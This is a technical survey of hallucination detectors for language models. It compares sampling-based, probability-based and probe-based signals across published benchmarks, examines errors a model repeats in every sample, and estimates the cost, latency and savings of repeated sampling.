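Researchers usually test a new detector on their own choice of models, prompts and questions, which makes published scores hard to compare. Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets in one framework. For each question, the model under test produced a main answer and five samples at temperature 1. Every detector that needed samples used the same five. The table gives average AUROCs over eight sets of questions, multiplied by 100, so a score of 50 is no better than chance.

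| Signal | Access needed | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 68.5 | 61.9 |
| Word overlap between samples | Text | 65.7 | 59.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore | Text | 72.9 | 62.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | Text | 73.7 | 62.6 |
| Semantic entropy | Text and probabilities | 62.5 | 59.0 |
| Perplexity | Probabilities | 76.0 | 66.6 |
| Self-evaluation | Probabilities | 71.6 | 76.9 |
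| SAPLMA | Internal states and labels | 81.0 | 80.9 |

SAPLMA was the only signal that did well on both models. Perplexity beat both versions of SelfCheckGPT without sampling extra answers. Most signals scored several points lower on Qwen3 8B, and the two versions of SelfCheckGPT dropped by about eleven, but self-evaluation improved and came second. An operator who changes models therefore needs to retest the detector.

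More access to a model's internals did not always bring a better result. CCS, a probe that learns from internal states without labels, scored 55.5 on Llama 3.1 8B, well below stated confidence. Li and colleagues trained SAPLMA on 60% of each dataset and tested it on 20%, so it had labeled examples from the same datasets, which a new deployment would lack. The trivia test set for one model had 1,964 answers, which implies nearly 6,000 labeled answers for training.

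Semantic entropy did surprisingly badly, perhaps partly because Li and colleagues weighted each sample by its likelihood instead of giving all five equal weight. If the likelihood covers every token of a long answer, the log-likelihoods of two samples can easily differ by 10, which gives the likelier sample about 22,000 times the weight of the other. The entropy then falls toward zero even if the samples disagree. This would explain why semantic entropy scored 50.9 on math problems, where Llama's answers contain long chains of reasoning, while SelfCheckGPT with entailment scored 81.0 from the same five samples. An operator can avoid the problem by using each group's share of the samples, as in the bridge example.

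Li and colleagues ran SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore and with entailment, but not its prompt variant, which had beaten the entailment model by a wide margin on FavaMultiSamples. The figures above therefore probably understate how well sampling can work with a good comparison model.

The averages for question answering hide large differences between tasks. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, rounded to whole numbers:

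| Task | SelfCheckGPT with entailment | Perplexity | Self-evaluation | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 74 | 76 | 72 | 81 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 71 | 71 | 73 | 78 |
| Summaries | 64 | 64 | 64 | 67 |
| Math problems | 81 | 78 | 80 | 83 |
| Questions about scientific theorems | 53 | 64 | 66 | 70 |
| Code | 55 | 64 | 69 | 71 |
| Calls to software tools | 66 | 83 | 63 | 93 |
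| Multilingual reading questions | 66 | 69 | 50 | 68 |

Even within question answering, results depend heavily on the kind of question. On trivia, SelfCheckGPT with entailment scored 92.0, slightly ahead of SAPLMA at 91.7. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it scored only 66.6, while SAPLMA scored 76.9.

Entailment models do poorly on code and tool calls, probably because they are trained on ordinary sentences. The BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT did much better, scoring 79 on tool calls and 74 on scientific theorems. It uses the same samples, so an operator who has already drawn them can try both comparisons with little extra work.

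### How the results change on a larger model

Li and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B on seven of the datasets. The averages below are simple means of their results on those seven for the small and large models.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 68.5 | 70.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | 70.2 | 64.5 |
| Perplexity | 73.9 | 71.8 |
| Self-evaluation | 72.2 | 74.0 |
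| SAPLMA | 80.9 | 75.7 |

Comparing samples worked slightly better than asking for a confidence rating on the small model, but the rating was clearly better on the large one, even though it needs only one short reply. Li and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is poorly aligned with the truth and that sampling is usually more reliable, but their results on their largest model don't support that ranking. Although one large model is limited evidence, it is the closest of their models to what companies now deploy, and the weak results for semantic entropy on GPT-5.4 also count against the ranking.

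Token probabilities worked better on GPT-5.4. Pawar and colleagues tested a score called TopK, which combines the average uncertainty over tokens with the variation in confidence between samples. It beat standard semantic entropy on all seven sets of questions, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.81, even though the interface returned only one candidate token at each position. They also trained classifiers on semantic and token signals together. A classifier that used both for every question came first in nearly half of the comparisons across all their models and datasets, but it needs labeled answers. Each dataset had 30 to 200 examples, and on every one the leading method's confidence interval overlapped at least one competitor's.

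### How long each signal takes

Li and colleagues timed the detectors on Llama 3.2 3B, using a single Nvidia H800 processor and up to 100 examples from each of four datasets.

| Signal | Seconds per 100 examples | Extra tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | 0 |
| Stated confidence | 10.9 | 3 |
| Self-evaluation | 173.9 | 68 |
| Word overlap between samples | 435.3 | 224 |
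| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | 441.1 | 224 |
| Semantic entropy | 443.8 | 224 |

The sampling methods spend nearly all of their time generating the five extra answers. Word overlap takes almost no computing, so the difference between 435 and 441 seconds is roughly the time needed to run the entailment model. A faster comparison method would therefore save very little time. Self-evaluation is also slow because the model writes more text, an average of 68 tokens per evaluation compared with 3 for stated confidence. The sampling method SAR is listed at 5.1 seconds although it needs the same five answers, so that figure seems to leave out the sampling time.

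The timing runs also suggest how much a probe's performance depends on the amount of training data. SAPLMA's AUROC averaged 58.3 with at most 60 training examples per dataset, compared with 72.5 in the full evaluation on the same four datasets and model. The exact drop is uncertain because the test sets in the timing runs held only about 20 examples each, but an operator with a few dozen labels will probably get worse results than the tables above show.

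### Flaws in the tests themselves

A detector's score should have a fixed direction, with higher values meaning more risk. Li and colleagues chose each score's direction on the test set, so none of their AUROCs is below 50. A detector with an AUROC of 45, which ranks answers slightly the wrong way, would appear as 55. An operator without labels can't make that correction, so AUROCs in the low 50s are little evidence that a detector works. Pawar and colleagues didn't reverse such results, and they report an AUROC of 0.409 for one of their trained classifiers.

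Small test sets add to the uncertainty. On one coding set with only 33 usable answers from Llama 3.2 3B, SelfCheckGPT with entailment scored 52.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 76.

The labels can also be wrong. In OpenHalDet, GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with reference answers and marked it as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. It could mark a correct answer as a hallucination if the references didn't include that answer. This error seems most likely for summaries, because many sentences can be faithful to the same article. Such errors may partly explain why every detector did poorly on summaries.

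Labeling answers by word overlap would take less work but be riskier. If the reference answer is "1932", a correct reply that also explains the history of the bridge shares only a small fraction of its words with the reference and may be marked wrong. A detector that gives long answers high risk scores would then look accurate even if it measured only length.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) shows how such problems can combine. It compared six detectors on 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of the six, including semantic entropy, tended to give correct answers higher risk scores than wrong ones, and Cherif reversed their scores after seeing this pattern. The most striking result, an AUROC of 0.932 for a consistency check on school science questions, is based on only five wrong answers.

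The main ranking in *HalluScan* is flawed because it pools three sets of questions with very different error rates. The models got 93% of one set wrong, 74% of another and 2.5% of the third. A score that only identified which set a question came from would reach a pooled AUROC of about 0.91, far above the 0.688 of the best detector. Pooled figures therefore can't show whether a detector finds the wrong answers within a set. Operators who mix easy and hard questions in their own tests can avoid this problem by calculating the AUROC separately for each type.

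### Choosing a signal by access and task

An operator with text-only access can choose between stated confidence and sampling. Stated confidence is the sensible first test on a large model because it costs little. For short factual answers and math problems, samples may add useful information, and a language model should compare them if the budget allows. Semantic entropy is worth considering for deciding which questions the model should refuse, and the share of samples in each meaning group is enough for that purpose.

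If the interface returns token probabilities, perplexity is the natural baseline. It requires no extra answers, and on small models it beat most sampling methods at question answering and tool calls. A signal that needs more computation should beat perplexity on the operator's own labeled answers before it goes into use. Self-evaluation is worth including in the same test, since it beat perplexity on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Neither probability-based score is available to users of GPT-6 Astra, whose interface does not return token probabilities.

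Operators who run their own model and have thousands of labeled answers should try a supervised probe. For tool calls, it performed far better than every text-only method. They will need to retrain it whenever they change the model, because its inputs are that model's activations.

For some tasks, a direct check is better than any of these signals. None of the four signals in the task table scored above 67 on summaries, but software can compare a summary with its source document. It can also run code against tests.

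## Errors that the model repeats in every sample

Every sampling method treats disagreement between samples as the warning sign, so it accepts any answer that the model gives every time. The model may repeat an answer because its training data stated a fact often and correctly, but a popular falsehood has the same effect. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) give an example from Llama 3 8B Instruct in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. When asked who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, the model chose Rosa Parks, even when they varied the prompt. Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier. The researchers suspect that the model learned the version of the story that is more common online.

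### How much sampling can miss

In the example deployment, the 60% ceiling applies however many samples the operator draws. At $50 each, the 200 repeated errors cost $10,000 a day.

Errors that recur in nearly every sample are also hard to catch. Suppose a model makes a false claim in 90% of its answers, and the operator flags a claim when its score, the share of samples that disagree with it, is 0.3 or more. With five samples, at least two must disagree, and the chance of that is about 8%. With 20 samples, at least six must disagree, and the chance falls to about 1%. The extra samples only bring the score closer to its long-run average of 0.1. A lower threshold would catch the claim but would also flag more correct answers.

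Repeated errors limit the AUROC too. They get the lowest possible risk score, so each one can at best tie with a right answer, and a tie counts as half. If r is the share of errors that are repeated, then

AUROC ≤ (1 − r) + r/2 = 1 − r/2,

which is 0.80 for r = 0.4.

The 40% is an assumption, but operators can measure the share for their own model. They could take 50 answers they know are wrong, draw ten samples for each question, and count the errors that recur in all ten. If 20 do, the estimate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 54%.

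### Errors that survive a changed prompt

Ganesh and colleagues separated errors that change with the prompt from errors that do not. They tested 16 open models, the newest from the Llama 3 family, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, with 10 to 50 versions of the prompt for each question. For each version, they took the option with the lowest perplexity instead of sampling at random, so any change in the answer came from the prompt. An answer counted as stable if two randomly chosen versions led to the same option at least 80% of the time. With 20 versions, at least 18 must agree.

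Most errors on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, were stable, meaning that no version of the prompt changed them. Far more errors varied on Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions. We can calculate the minimum share of stable errors from the published accuracy and stability figures. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the same answer to every version of 83% of the questions. Its average accuracy was 39%, so it answered at most 39% of the questions correctly every time. It therefore answered at least 44% wrongly every time, which is at least 72% of its errors.

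| Model and benchmark | Average accuracy | Questions whose answer changed | Errors that no version changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat, TruthfulQA | 33% | 22% | at least 67% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TruthfulQA | 39% | 17% | at least 72% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, Med-HALT | 35% | 61% | at least 7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Med-HALT | 35% | 31% | at least 53% |

The two models are equally accurate on Med-HALT, but the newer one changes its answers half as often. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many of its errors repeat.

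The TruthfulQA figures may overstate how persistent these errors are, because the prompt versions differed only in the order of six example questions placed before the real one. Rewording the question itself might change more answers. Still, the pattern fits the *OpenHalDet* results, where SelfCheckGPT did far worse on TruthfulQA than on trivia.

Ganesh and colleagues also conclude that hallucination detectors measure consistency, not correctness. They compared the average scores of four simple detectors across the 16 models. On TruthfulQA, none of the four detectors' scores differed statistically significantly between right and wrong answers, while all four distinguished stable answers from unstable ones. On Med-HALT and a third benchmark, however, six of the eight comparisons between right and wrong answers were significant, so the conclusion is too strong as a general rule. The detector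 they call SelfCheck differs from SelfCheckGPT because it uses the model's answer to one yes-or-no question and draws no samples.

One Med-HALT example concerns a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. The version of Llama 3 8B without post-training chose different drugs when the order of the options changed. The post-trained version chose tetracycline every time, although tetracycline, unlike amoxicillin, has known risks in pregnancy.

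### How post-training makes wrong answers more certain

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, suggests that this difference is typical. It compared five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training, using 22,267 factual questions. The researchers measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. Each model gave 38 to 104 such answers before post-training and 560 to 2,061 after it, or 10 to 35 times as many. About 4% of Mistral 7B's answers at this confidence level were wrong before post-training, compared with 25% after it. The errors include claims that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars* and that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*.

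Chat formatting explains part of the increase. When Huang and colleagues gave the post-trained Mistral 7B plain questions without the chat format, its confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864, which was still about 14 times as many as the original model made. (The paper's main comparison gives 1,366 instead of 1,630 for the same model and format, so the ratios are only approximate.)

The number of confident errors also rose with each stage of post-training in Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1 8B. There were 63 before post-training, 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences between answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Confident right answers rose too, from 6% to 25% of all questions, but confident errors grew faster.

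Huang and colleagues trace part of the effect to the formula used in preference training. In direct preference optimization, a common method, the model learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The loss for each pair is

ln(1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ measures how far training has shifted the model's log-probabilities toward the preferred answer, and β is a constant. The loss is 0.13 at βΔ = 2 and 0.02 at βΔ = 4, but it never reaches zero. Training can therefore always lower it a little by making the preferred answer even more likely, whether or not the model has learned any facts that support it. Huang and colleagues tried limiting this growth. The limit cut confident errors by 35% after eight passes over the training data but by only 2% after one, and it is available only to people who train the model.

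One study drew ten samples per question at temperature 0.7 to find out whether sampling exposes confident errors. The persistence rate was 68.4% for Mistral 7B and 72.3% for Qwen3 8B, and the right answer appeared in only about 7% and 6% of the samples, respectively. The paper defines "persistence" in one place as the share of errors that recur and in another as the share of samples that repeat the error. Under the second definition, a typical confident error would score about 0.3 on a consistency check instead of 0, and an operator would have some chance of catching it.

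Agreement between samples was nearly useless for separating 500 confident wrong answers from 500 confident right ones, with AUROCs of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen. Raising the temperature to 1.0 lowered persistence to 44% for Mistral and 50% for Qwen, but raised the AUROCs only to 0.548 and 0.525, probably because the right answers also varied more. The paper also reports that the check catches 95% of Qwen's errors with no false alarms. That would require an AUROC of at least 0.95, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong.

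Huang and colleagues chose these answers for their high confidence, so the results do not describe errors in general. Confident errors made up 5% to 16% of all wrong answers from the five post-trained models. If 68% of Mistral's confident errors recur, those recurring errors account for about 7% of all its errors. The total share of errors that recur is probably higher, because less confident errors can recur too.

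Majority voting did little better. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, voting over ten samples removed 22 of 324 confident errors. Signals from inside the model were more useful. Even among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, the exact confidence value had an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral and 0.72 for Qwen. A probe on a late layer of Mistral 7B reached about 0.80.

### False statements that build on earlier ones

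In a long answer, each sentence becomes part of the text that the model continues. If the model wrongly writes that a bridge opened in 1935, it may then write that the bridge turned 65 in 2000. It can assign the second statement a probability close to 1, because the second follows from the first.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied whether one unsupported claim leads to another in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A Claude model with web search judged whether evidence supported each claim. In the largest model, 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 50% of those that followed an unsupported claim, a ratio of 1.71. In the smallest model, the ratio was only 1.08. Difficult topics could produce the same pattern, since errors cluster there. But the ratio stayed above 1 when Chakrabarti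 looked only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claims. In the largest model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. There were also more of the later claims, 10,900 compared with 2,858 first ones. Chakrabarti overstates the result by describing detectors of this kind as blind to the later errors. The score drops by only about a third, and because the comparison covers only false claims, it doesn't show how many of them a detector would miss.

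The effect on a consistency check depends on where each sample starts. SelfCheckGPT draws every sample from the original prompt, so a sample contains the 1935 date only if the model makes that mistake again. If software regenerates one sentence at a time and keeps the text before it, every sample builds on the same mistake. Operators should therefore generate complete new answers or ask about each fact separately, as ConFactCheck does.

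### Dangerous medical answers with high agreement

The clearest evidence that repeated errors can be serious comes from radiology. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 written multiple-choice questions. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to harm, delay or serious mismanagement if someone acted on them. Wind and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly and scored agreement on a scale where 100 means every sample chose the same option.

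Without supporting documents, the models answered 73.5% of the questions correctly. Agreement was almost as high on high-risk wrong answers (87.8 on average) as on right ones (94.9). High-risk errors made up 12.0% of all answers, and two thirds of them (8.0% of all answers) had an agreement of at least 80. If the agreement score is one minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum, scaled to 100, a score of 80 on a question with four options requires at least 19 of 20 samples to match.

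Wind and colleagues tried majority voting on eight of the 34 models, mostly with 20 samples per question, and the share of high-risk errors fell only from 9.4% to 9.1%. A short explanation written by clinicians helped far more, reducing high-risk errors across all 34 models from 12.0% to 2.6%. This is the most that outside evidence could be expected to help, because the clinicians knew the right answer when they wrote the explanation.

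Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate agreement, because a model has only four or five answers to choose from. The closest evidence for free text from a commercial model is the GPT-5.4 test described earlier. In that test, the samples for a hallucinated answer often all fell into one meaning group, though loose grouping may have made this look more common than it was. On this evidence, the 40% assumed for the example deployment is plausible, but the true share could easily be much higher or lower.

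### Rewording the question

Some repeated errors depend on the wording of the question. For example, a model might answer 1935 in every sample when asked "When did the bridge open?" but 1932 when asked "In what year did traffic first cross the bridge?" Asking both questions would reveal an inconsistency that repeating the first would not.

In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) identified two kinds of hallucination that sampling one model with one prompt can miss. Question-level hallucinations arise from how the question is worded, and model-level hallucinations from the particular model. Their method also asks the question in other words with the same meaning, to catch the first kind, and gets answers from another model, to catch the second. They report that SAC3 beat the leading detectors of the time on several sets of questions and open-ended tasks.

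For their third benchmark, Wiki-FACTOR, Ganesh and colleagues used software to write ten paraphrases of each prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct changed its choice on 42% of the prompts. By the same calculation as before, at least 18% of its errors stayed the same across all ten paraphrases. Some of the changes may be artifacts, because they did not check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Rewording can also change right answers, which causes false alarms.

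Rewording is least likely to help with misconceptions. A model that has learned the popular story about Rosa Parks will probably repeat it however the user phrases the question. But an operator who already draws ten samples can try rewording without drawing more, by using a different wording for half of them. In a system that retrieves documents, a new wording may also retrieve different ones, so a changed answer doesn't always mean that the model itself is uncertain.

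### Asking a different model

A second model can expose a repeated error if it does not make the same mistake. Suppose three models are each wrong on 20% of a set of questions with four options. If their errors were independent and they picked wrong options at random, all three would choose the same wrong option on only

0.2³ × (1/3)² ≈ 0.0009

of the questions, or about one in 1,100. Real models share errors far more often. Wind and colleagues combined models in groups of three and took the majority vote on the 200 radiology questions. The table shows the results for three of their groups, without supporting documents.

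| Models | Questions wrong by majority vote | All three chose the same wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 27 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 14 |
| Qwen3 4B, 14B and 32B | 40 | 15 |

Between a third and a half of the errors that remained after the vote were unanimous. Comparing any two models from a group would not have caught them. Choosing models from different companies did not guarantee independence, since the group with the highest share of unanimous errors combined models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. All 34 models in the study got one question wrong, and 33 of them chose a high-risk option.

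These counts are small and come from a single medical specialty. The exam format may also increase the overlap, because exam questions often include one especially plausible wrong option. Free text allows many more wrong answers, so two models that invent a date will seldom invent the same one. They are more likely to share a misconception, because they learn from much of the same public text.

If a second model makes a share s of the first model's repeated errors, the most that the two checks can find together is

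1 − r × s

of all errors. With r = 0.4 and s between a third and a half, the ceiling rises from 60% to between 80% and 87%. In the example deployment, that means 100 to 133 additional errors a day. This may be optimistic, since the errors that one model repeats most firmly are probably also the ones that other models share.

The second model's own mistakes cause false alarms. If it is wrong on 10% of the questions that the first model answers correctly, it will dispute 950 of the 9,500 right answers each day. A more accurate second model would raise fewer false alarms, but an operator who has one should consider using it to write the answers instead. The groups that Wind and colleagues tested were slightly less accurate, on average, than their best member.

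### Consulting the second model only when needed

Asking a second model about every answer costs money, so an operator may want to consult it only for some, such as those where the samples disagree. This can help separate real errors from false alarms, but it never finds errors that the model repeats in every sample, because the samples agree on them.

Suppose the consistency check in the example deployment flags all 300 errors that vary, along with 1,000 right answers. If the operator sends only these 1,300 answers to the second model, the 200 repeated errors go undetected. Sending the 8,700 unflagged answers instead could expose 100 to 133 of them. But this takes almost seven times as many calls, and a second model that is wrong 10% of the time would contradict 850 right answers.

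The operator can reduce that number by checking only claims where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as a drug dose or the limit of an insurance policy. Token probabilities can narrow the selection further. In the confident group studied by Huang and colleagues, they still separated right answers from wrong ones to some degree, while agreement between samples was close to chance at doing so. An operator with access to token probabilities should start with the unanimous answers that have the lowest ones. When the two models disagree, someone still has to decide which one is right by consulting an outside source or a person who knows the subject.

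## What repeated sampling costs and how to reduce it

Operators pay for every sample, including those that only confirm a correct answer. A consistency check with N samples needs N further generations, and the prompt variant of SelfCheckGPT adds one comparison call for each sentence and sample. If one generation costs g, one comparison costs c and the answer has S sentences, the extra cost per answer is

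N × (g + S × c).

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* lists that model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. In the example deployment, an answer has a 1,000-token prompt and 300 tokens of output, so the cost of generating a sample, g, is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 cents. A comparison takes about 360 input tokens (a 300-token sample, a 30-token sentence and 30 tokens of instructions) and one output token, so its cost, c, is about 0.073 cents. For a ten-sentence answer, each sample adds about 0.5 + 10 × 0.073 = 1.23 cents.

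The 10,000 answers themselves cost $50 a day. The check costs far more:

| Extra cost per day | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the samples | $250 | $1,000 |
| Comparing them | $365 | $1,460 |
| Total | $615 | $2,460 |

The comparisons cost more than the samples because the operator sends each sample to the comparison model ten times, once per sentence. In the *OpenHalDet* timings, where a small local model made the comparisons, generation took nearly all the time.

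Five samples cost about 6 cents per answer, compared with $1.33 for a human reader. At $50 per escaped error, the check covers its own cost if it leads someone to stop 13 errors a day, out of the 300 it could at best flag. Going from five samples to 20 adds $1,845 a day, so it would have to stop another 37. That is a lot to ask, since detection improves only slowly after the first five samples. (Neither figure includes the cost of dealing with false alarms.)

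### Reasoning tokens

Before answering, many current models write out reasoning that the user never sees. If the provider bills this reasoning as output, 3,000 reasoning tokens add 3 cents to a generation that otherwise costs half a cent. The daily cost then rises from $50 to $350 for the main answers, from $250 to $1,750 for five samples, and from $1,000 to $7,000 for 20 samples.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that turns off this up-front thinking. But an operator who turns it off only for the samples is no longer testing the system that wrote the main answer. Turning off reasoning in the comparison model is safer. Even 100 reasoning tokens per comparison would add $500 a day with five samples, and allowing the model to reason did not improve SelfCheckGPT's comparisons in the test by Sawczyn and colleagues.

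A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* reports a test in which an average task cost $2.29 with Claude Sonnet 5 and $1.97 with Claude Opus 4.8, although Sonnet's price per token was 40% lower. Sonnet must therefore have used roughly twice as many tokens. Anthropic has since made a lower introductory price permanent, at which the Sonnet task would cost about $1.53. Claude 4.7 and later models also split the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier ones, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Operators should therefore estimate costs from token counts measured on the model they plan to use.

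### Discounts and cheaper comparisons

The largest saving in the example comes from using a cheaper model for comparisons. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at one twentieth of Sonnet 5.5's price for prompts of this length, which lowers the cost of comparisons from $365 to $18 a day. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, small open models did this task nearly as well as large ones, so the loss of accuracy may be small, but the operator should measure this loss on labeled answers. An entailment model run on the operator's own machine has no fee, but it did poorly on varied answers.

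Prompt caching lowers the cost of the samples. The provider stores the processed prompt when the main answer is requested, and the sample requests can reuse it if they begin with the same text. For Sonnet 5.5, storing a prompt for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each reuse costs 0.05 times the normal price. Caching doesn't make output cheaper, so it saves little when a model writes thousands of reasoning tokens. Very short prompts may also fall below a provider's minimum length for caching.

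Batch processing halves the price of input and output, but the results arrive later, so it doesn't suit live chat. The discounts can be combined:

| Daily cost with five samples | Samples | Comparisons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $250 | $365 | $615 |
| Prompt caching | $160 | $365 | $525 |
| Haiku 5.5 for comparisons | $250 | $18 | $268 |
| Batch processing | $125 | $183 | $308 |
| All three | $80 | $9 | $89 |

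The last row assumes that every sample finds its prompt in the cache.

An operator could also ask the comparison model about all ten sentences in one call. The operator would then send each sample once instead of ten times, cutting the comparison bill at Sonnet's price from $365 to roughly $75. The model might judge ten sentences less carefully than one, so this also needs testing.

### Waiting time

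The cost of sampling grows with the number of samples, but the waiting time need not, because the samples don't depend on one another and can be generated at the same time. Suppose a generation takes five seconds and a comparison takes half a second. Running five samples and 50 comparisons one after another would add 50 seconds to the user's wait. Requesting the samples together with the main answer, and then running all the comparisons at once, would add about half a second.

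In practice the delay is somewhat longer, because the check has to wait for the slowest sample. If 2% of requests are unusually slow, the chance that at least one of five is slow is about 10%, and for 20 it is 33%. The operator can set a deadline and score the answer with whatever samples have arrived by then. Sending the samples at the same instant as the main answer also makes caching slightly less useful, since the cache may still be empty. A user who normally watches the answer appear word by word must wait for the whole text, unless the operator shows it first and marks doubtful sentences afterwards.

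Parallel requests can also exceed the provider's rate limits. With 20 samples, the example deployment makes 200,000 extra generations and two million comparisons a day.

### Majority voting on stronger models

There is some evidence that repeated sampling has become a poor use of money, but it concerns majority voting. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested voting on two Gemini 2.5 models with 3 to 20 samples per question. A separate model read the samples and picked the most consistent answer instead of counting votes.

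On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, taking 20 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but used about 20 times as many tokens. Loo tested this model on 250 questions, so the gain was one more correct answer. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 98% to 99.2% with three samples and to 99.6% with 15, which used about 15 times as many tokens as one sample.

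Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at around ten samples and fell slightly after 15. Loo takes the fall as evidence that extra samples add noise to problems the model already solves. But with so few questions, it could be due to chance, or the model that picked the answer may have had trouble with 20 long solutions. Loo acknowledges that both benchmarks may be too easy for these models.

Loo measured whether voting improved the final answer, not whether disagreement between samples revealed errors, so sampling may still be useful for detection. Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one, but a consistency check can flag an error even when every sample is wrong, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

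On MATH-500, voting cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate by about four fifths, from 2% to 0.4%. This is mildly encouraging for detection, because voting can correct an error only when other samples give a different answer, and a consistency check looks for such differences. The flat result on HotpotQA is harder to interpret, because the model may have repeated its errors, which a check would miss, or scattered its answers, which a check would flag.

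Better models make each detected error more expensive because there are fewer errors to catch. Suppose a check with five samples costs 6.15 cents per answer and catches 60% of errors. Each caught error costs about $2 if 5% of answers are wrong, and about $20 if only 0.5% are. If each error causes a loss of $50, the check stops paying for itself when the error rate falls to about 0.2%, or to a somewhat higher rate once false alarms are included.

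### Stopping once the samples agree

Operators can save samples on easy questions by drawing them one at a time. Adaptive consistency, a method from 2023, counts the votes v₁ and v₂ for the two most common answers so far. It then estimates p, the share of votes that the leader would get against its rival if sampling went on forever. The estimate is a probability distribution,

p ~ Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1),

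and sampling stops when the probability that p exceeds one half reaches 95%. If all n samples agree, that probability is 1 − (1/2)^(n+1), or 94% for three samples and 97% for four, so four identical answers are enough. If one sample disagrees, the leader needs six votes.

Loo cites a reduction in samples of up to 7.9 times, with a loss of less than 0.1% in accuracy. The reduction depends heavily on the questions. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (Yoon, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods with a maximum of 40 samples. With Gemma 3 4B, adaptive consistency used an average of 10.6 samples for MATH-500, but about 27 for problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder contest. With Qwen2.5 3B on the 2025 AIME, it used fewer samples than plain voting (36.7 compared with 40) but more tokens (about 42,000 compared with 36,000), probably because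 each separate request sends the prompt again.

These stopping rules were designed to find the leading answer, whereas a detector measures how much the samples disagree. A detector can therefore also stop once disagreement is clear. If the operator flags a claim that at least two of five samples contradict, software can stop after two contradictions or four agreements, because the remaining samples can't change the result. But this saves only one sample in five when all of them agree, and for a ten-sentence answer, sampling must continue until every sentence has a result.

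Larger savings mean missing more errors. For example, the operator could draw two samples and add three more only if either disagrees with the answer. If 15% of answers need the extra three, the average falls to 2.45 samples and the daily cost falls from $615 to about $300. But if the model makes the same false claim in 60% of its answers, the two-step version misses it 46% of the time, compared with 34% when the operator always draws five samples and applies the two-contradiction rule. Sampling one at a time is also slower, because each request waits for the one before it.

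### Giving confident answers more weight

Four agreeing samples may be more than the operator needs if the model was very confident in each. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes ReASC, a method that considers confidence when deciding whether to stop sampling. ReASC calculates confidence at each token as the average of −ln p over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of two words, an even split of probability gives 0.69 and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 gives 1.20, so a higher value means the model favored fewer words. ReASC scores an answer by the least confident tenth of its passages, because a single doubtful step can ruin a solution.

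If the first answer's score passes a threshold, ReASC accepts that answer without drawing more. Otherwise it continues as adaptive consistency does, except that each answer adds

max(1, e^(0.7z))

votes, where z is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average. An average answer counts as one vote, and an answer one standard deviation above average counts as about two. Two such answers that agree are then enough to stop.

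With Gemma 3 4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, ReASC used about 70% less computation than voting with 16 samples, and accuracy stayed within 0.1 points. Most of that saving comes from stopping early, since adaptive consistency alone saved 62.5%. ReASC used 16% to 23% less computation than adaptive consistency, depending on whether Kim and colleagues set its threshold with or without labeled answers. On Omni-Math, a set of olympiad problems, ReASC was tested with five models and saved only 22% to 40% compared with full voting.

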